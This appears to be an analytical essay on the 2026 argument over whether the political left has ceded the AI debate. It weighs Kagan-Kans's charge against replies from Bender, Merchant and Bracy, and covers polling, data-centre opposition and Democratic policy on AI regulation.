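He accepts that people had reasons to be suspicious. The left-wing policy writer Matt Bruenig reminded him that the technology industry had spent the previous decade promoting cryptocurrencies. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 warning about an AI race, told him that newcomers hear executives say their product might destroy the world, see them keep building it, and conclude that the executives are either psychopaths or insincere.

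Kagan-Kans also names exceptions, including Sanders, Bores and the British journalist Aaron Bastani, who wrote a book about how automation could free people from work. He thinks left-wing politicians have generally done better than left-wing intellectuals. Bores says this is because politicians meet voters every day, and the voters are worried.

Kagan-Kans sees several consequences of declining the debate. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI told his followers that whoever reaches a big problem first sets the rules for discussing it. In Kagan-Kans's view, people who expect a bubble to burst will wait for that instead of preparing for job losses. He thinks the left also misses the chance to work out how AI could improve public services, what form a universal basic income should take, or whether a treaty could slow a race to superintelligence. 44% of Republican political consultants use AI at work every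 day, compared with 28% of Democratic ones, but Kagan-Kans has no evidence that n+1 caused this gap.

His evidence about the left is a selection of quotations, and he doesn't count how many left-wing articles took each view. Nearly all the people he quotes were writing about AI at the time. One reader complained in the comments that he had cited several sober criticisms and then accused the critics of plugging their ears. His quotations mostly show people denying that AI is very capable, which is different from refusing to discuss it.

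### Refusing to debate and denying the claim

An AI executive wrote about "AI denialism", and the business professor Ethan Mollick said that critics who dismiss AI as a scam weren't taking part in the conversation about its harms. Bender (2026) replied in *Resistance Isn't Denialism* that she and Hanna had written a book on the subject, and that they had rejected the boosters' and doomers' framing but had never opted out of the conversation. Mollick wanted critics to put AI through the hardest tests they could devise, but Bender answered that testing companies' products for them wasn't her job.

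Bender is right that she hasn't been silent. She and Hanna host a podcast that plays clips of people like Sanders and mocks them, and they defend ridicule as a method in 404 Media's *Ridicule as Praxis*. In *AGI*, Bender and Hanna (2025) spent an episode on AI 2027, a detailed scenario about the arrival of superintelligence. These are all public replies, so they count as engagement in the ordinary sense, and Schmid and Werner's experiments suggest that a hostile tone needn't make a reply much less persuasive. But people who choose a podcast devoted to debunking AI hype probably already agree with its hosts.

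Somebody could refuse to debate extinction while thinking it quite possible, and Torres comes close to this. In *Bounty available*, an Effective Altruism Forum member offered Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and another researcher up to $100 each for their direct arguments about extinction, persuasive or not. Torres responded, and the member understood Torres to believe that the risk is real but that the field trying to prevent it is broken.

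In a thread criticising news coverage of OpenAI, Bender wrote that AGI "is not a thing", and that anyone who claims otherwise has to prove it. That is a fair demand of someone who says AGI exists. But most people who warn about extinction say only that somebody may build it, and pointing out that it doesn't exist today doesn't answer them.

The capability results of 2026 are evidence against some of these denials but not others. In autumn 2025, n+1 predicted that AI's improvement, "already slowing", would stall. According to Kagan-Kans, three markedly better models came out within weeks, and Mythos followed in the spring. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #164*, an issue of his newsletter thezvi, that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved one of the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Results like that one are evidence against the claim that these systems can't do difficult intellectual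 work.

Bender argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn what the words mean. No test could refute this claim. If meaning requires a connection with the world that text can't supply, a model could prove any number of theorems without understanding one. But then the claim can't be used to predict which theorems the model will prove, or whose work it will take over. People who repeat it as a reason not to worry about AI are drawing a conclusion it doesn't support.

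Better models also make it harder to call very capable AI a fantasy. But they don't show that such an AI would escape control, which needs a separate argument, and they don't settle whether debating extinction helps AI companies. Bender and Hanna could be wrong about the technology and still be right that every panel on superintelligence makes the companies look more important.

### A technology that doesn't have to work well

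Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labour, answered Kagan-Kans within about a week in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He wrote that polls routinely show Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, that local coalitions were stopping data centres, and that laws to restrain AI had majority support in states such as New York, Colorado and California. He added that the public had cheered the actors and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Merchant suspected that people who called the left ignorant about AI wanted to change the terms of a debate the left was winning.

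He also answers a contradiction that several critics have noticed. The columnist Ross Douthat observes that left-wing writers often call AI useless and then warn that plutocrats will use it to oppress everyone. In *The left need sharper AI politics*, he counts this among the left's "irritable mental gestures". Kagan-Kans similarly mocks the idea that managers are replacing workers with something that can't do the job.

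Merchant's history of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines two centuries ago, shows why the two beliefs are compatible. He explains in *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026) that a skilled knitter made a stocking in one piece, while the wide frame let less skilled workers make pieces of cloth quickly and stitch them together. The stitched stockings fell apart sooner, but they were cheap and still threatened the knitters' living. Illustrators have told Merchant they are losing work in much the same way, when a company decides a mediocre AI image is good enough for an internal presentation. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, likewise says its case for fighting the AI industry holds "whether or not the technology even works well".

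This reply is strong on jobs but much weaker on extinction. A machine that works badly can still undercut a knitter, but it is unlikely to overpower a government. Merchant can leave the question of capability open because the harms he studies don't depend on it. A critic who wants to dismiss the danger of extinction has to argue that AI won't become capable enough to cause it.

Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, finds Merchant's reply persuasive but mostly sides with Kagan-Kans. She runs TechEquity, which leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups working on AI policy in California. She thinks it doesn't matter politically whether AGI is near, because AI is already changing society and the left needs a programme for it, which nobody can offer after conceding that the technology isn't important.

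Bracy also blames the left's language. Its advocates talk about "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance capitalism", while conservatives such as Steve Bannon talk about children, faith and what it means to be human. She had recently attended a conference in New Orleans hosted by the Future of Life Institute, whose 2023 letter Bender and Gebru had attacked. The attendees ranged from Sanders's end of politics to Bannon's, and Bracy wrote that she had never met 97% of them. They agreed on a joint declaration about how to govern AI.

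### Who has won what

Merchant and Kagan-Kans are partly measuring different things. Merchant points to public distrust and local victories, while Kagan-Kans cares about who will decide what happens when AI becomes far more powerful. The left could be ahead in public opinion and local fights but behind in influence over those later decisions.

Polls about data centres show Americans' distrust. In *Speaking to capital*, jodi7768 cites a Gallup poll in which about seven in ten oppose having one built nearby. A commenter under *US liberal and conservative voters hate AI and data centers*, who collected 2026 surveys by Pew, Gallup and Reuters/Ipsos, reports that hostility is only 10 to 20 percentage points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. So either many Republicans had their own reasons, or the left's arguments about electricity bills persuaded people who don't read left-wing magazines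 like The Nation.

Conservatives attribute much of the opposition to AI data centers to the left, as in National Review's *How the Left Convinced Americans That AI Data Centers Are the Root of All Evil*. But calling the opposition left-wing is also a good way to make Republicans abandon it. Bracy thinks the industry has mostly turned people against itself, through its conduct and the "almost comically villainous" way its billionaires talk. Merchant agrees that chief executives who promise to automate everyone's job are partly responsible. No poll shows how much each of these causes contributed.

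In the first three months of 2026, opponents blocked or delayed 75 data-centre projects worth $130 billion, about as many projects as in all of 2025, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power*. Companies may still build some of the delayed projects. Sanders has led the calls for a moratorium, but The Nation (2026) reports that Ron DeSantis and Marjorie Taylor Greene have raised concerns on the right.

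Some of the left's sympathisers worry that this success is a distraction. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) think the focus on data centres hides the growing wealth and political influence of the AI companies. A town that turns away a data centre protects its land and electricity supply, but gains no say over how the company tests a model it trains elsewhere.

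The left has achieved much less in Washington on rules for the most capable systems. In August, Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* reported that the party still had no position on regulating AI models, less than three months before the midterm elections. When asked what Democrats would do differently if they won Congress, Senator Ed Markey said they would hold hearings. Republicans at least had a recognisable approach, which was mostly to let companies build quickly to beat China. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* adds that Trump's plan would override state regulation. At the end of September, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

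The left's magazines did not necessarily lose this ground by dismissing chatbots. Republicans make federal policy because they won the 2024 elections. In New York, where Democrats are stronger, the AI safety law that Bores sponsored takes effect in January 2027. Sanders, the left's best-known politician, has also spoken up about AI. By April 2026 LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* was urging the British left to learn from him and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who treat AI that matches human intelligence as a near-term possibility and want to slow it down. Kagan-Kans's description of left-wing intellectuals may still hold, but the claim that the left as a whole ceded the subject to the right was out of date within a few months.

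The argument that refusing to engage cedes the debate fits Bender and Hanna's position better than it fits the left in general. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said at an Axios event that Congress badly needed people who work in AI to help it decide what to do. If the companies' sharpest critics consider very capable AI beneath discussion, legislators who ask for help with it will get that help from the companies or from people who fear extinction. Sanders got it from the latter. Maréchal asked around Washington how they had convinced him, and nobody could tell her.
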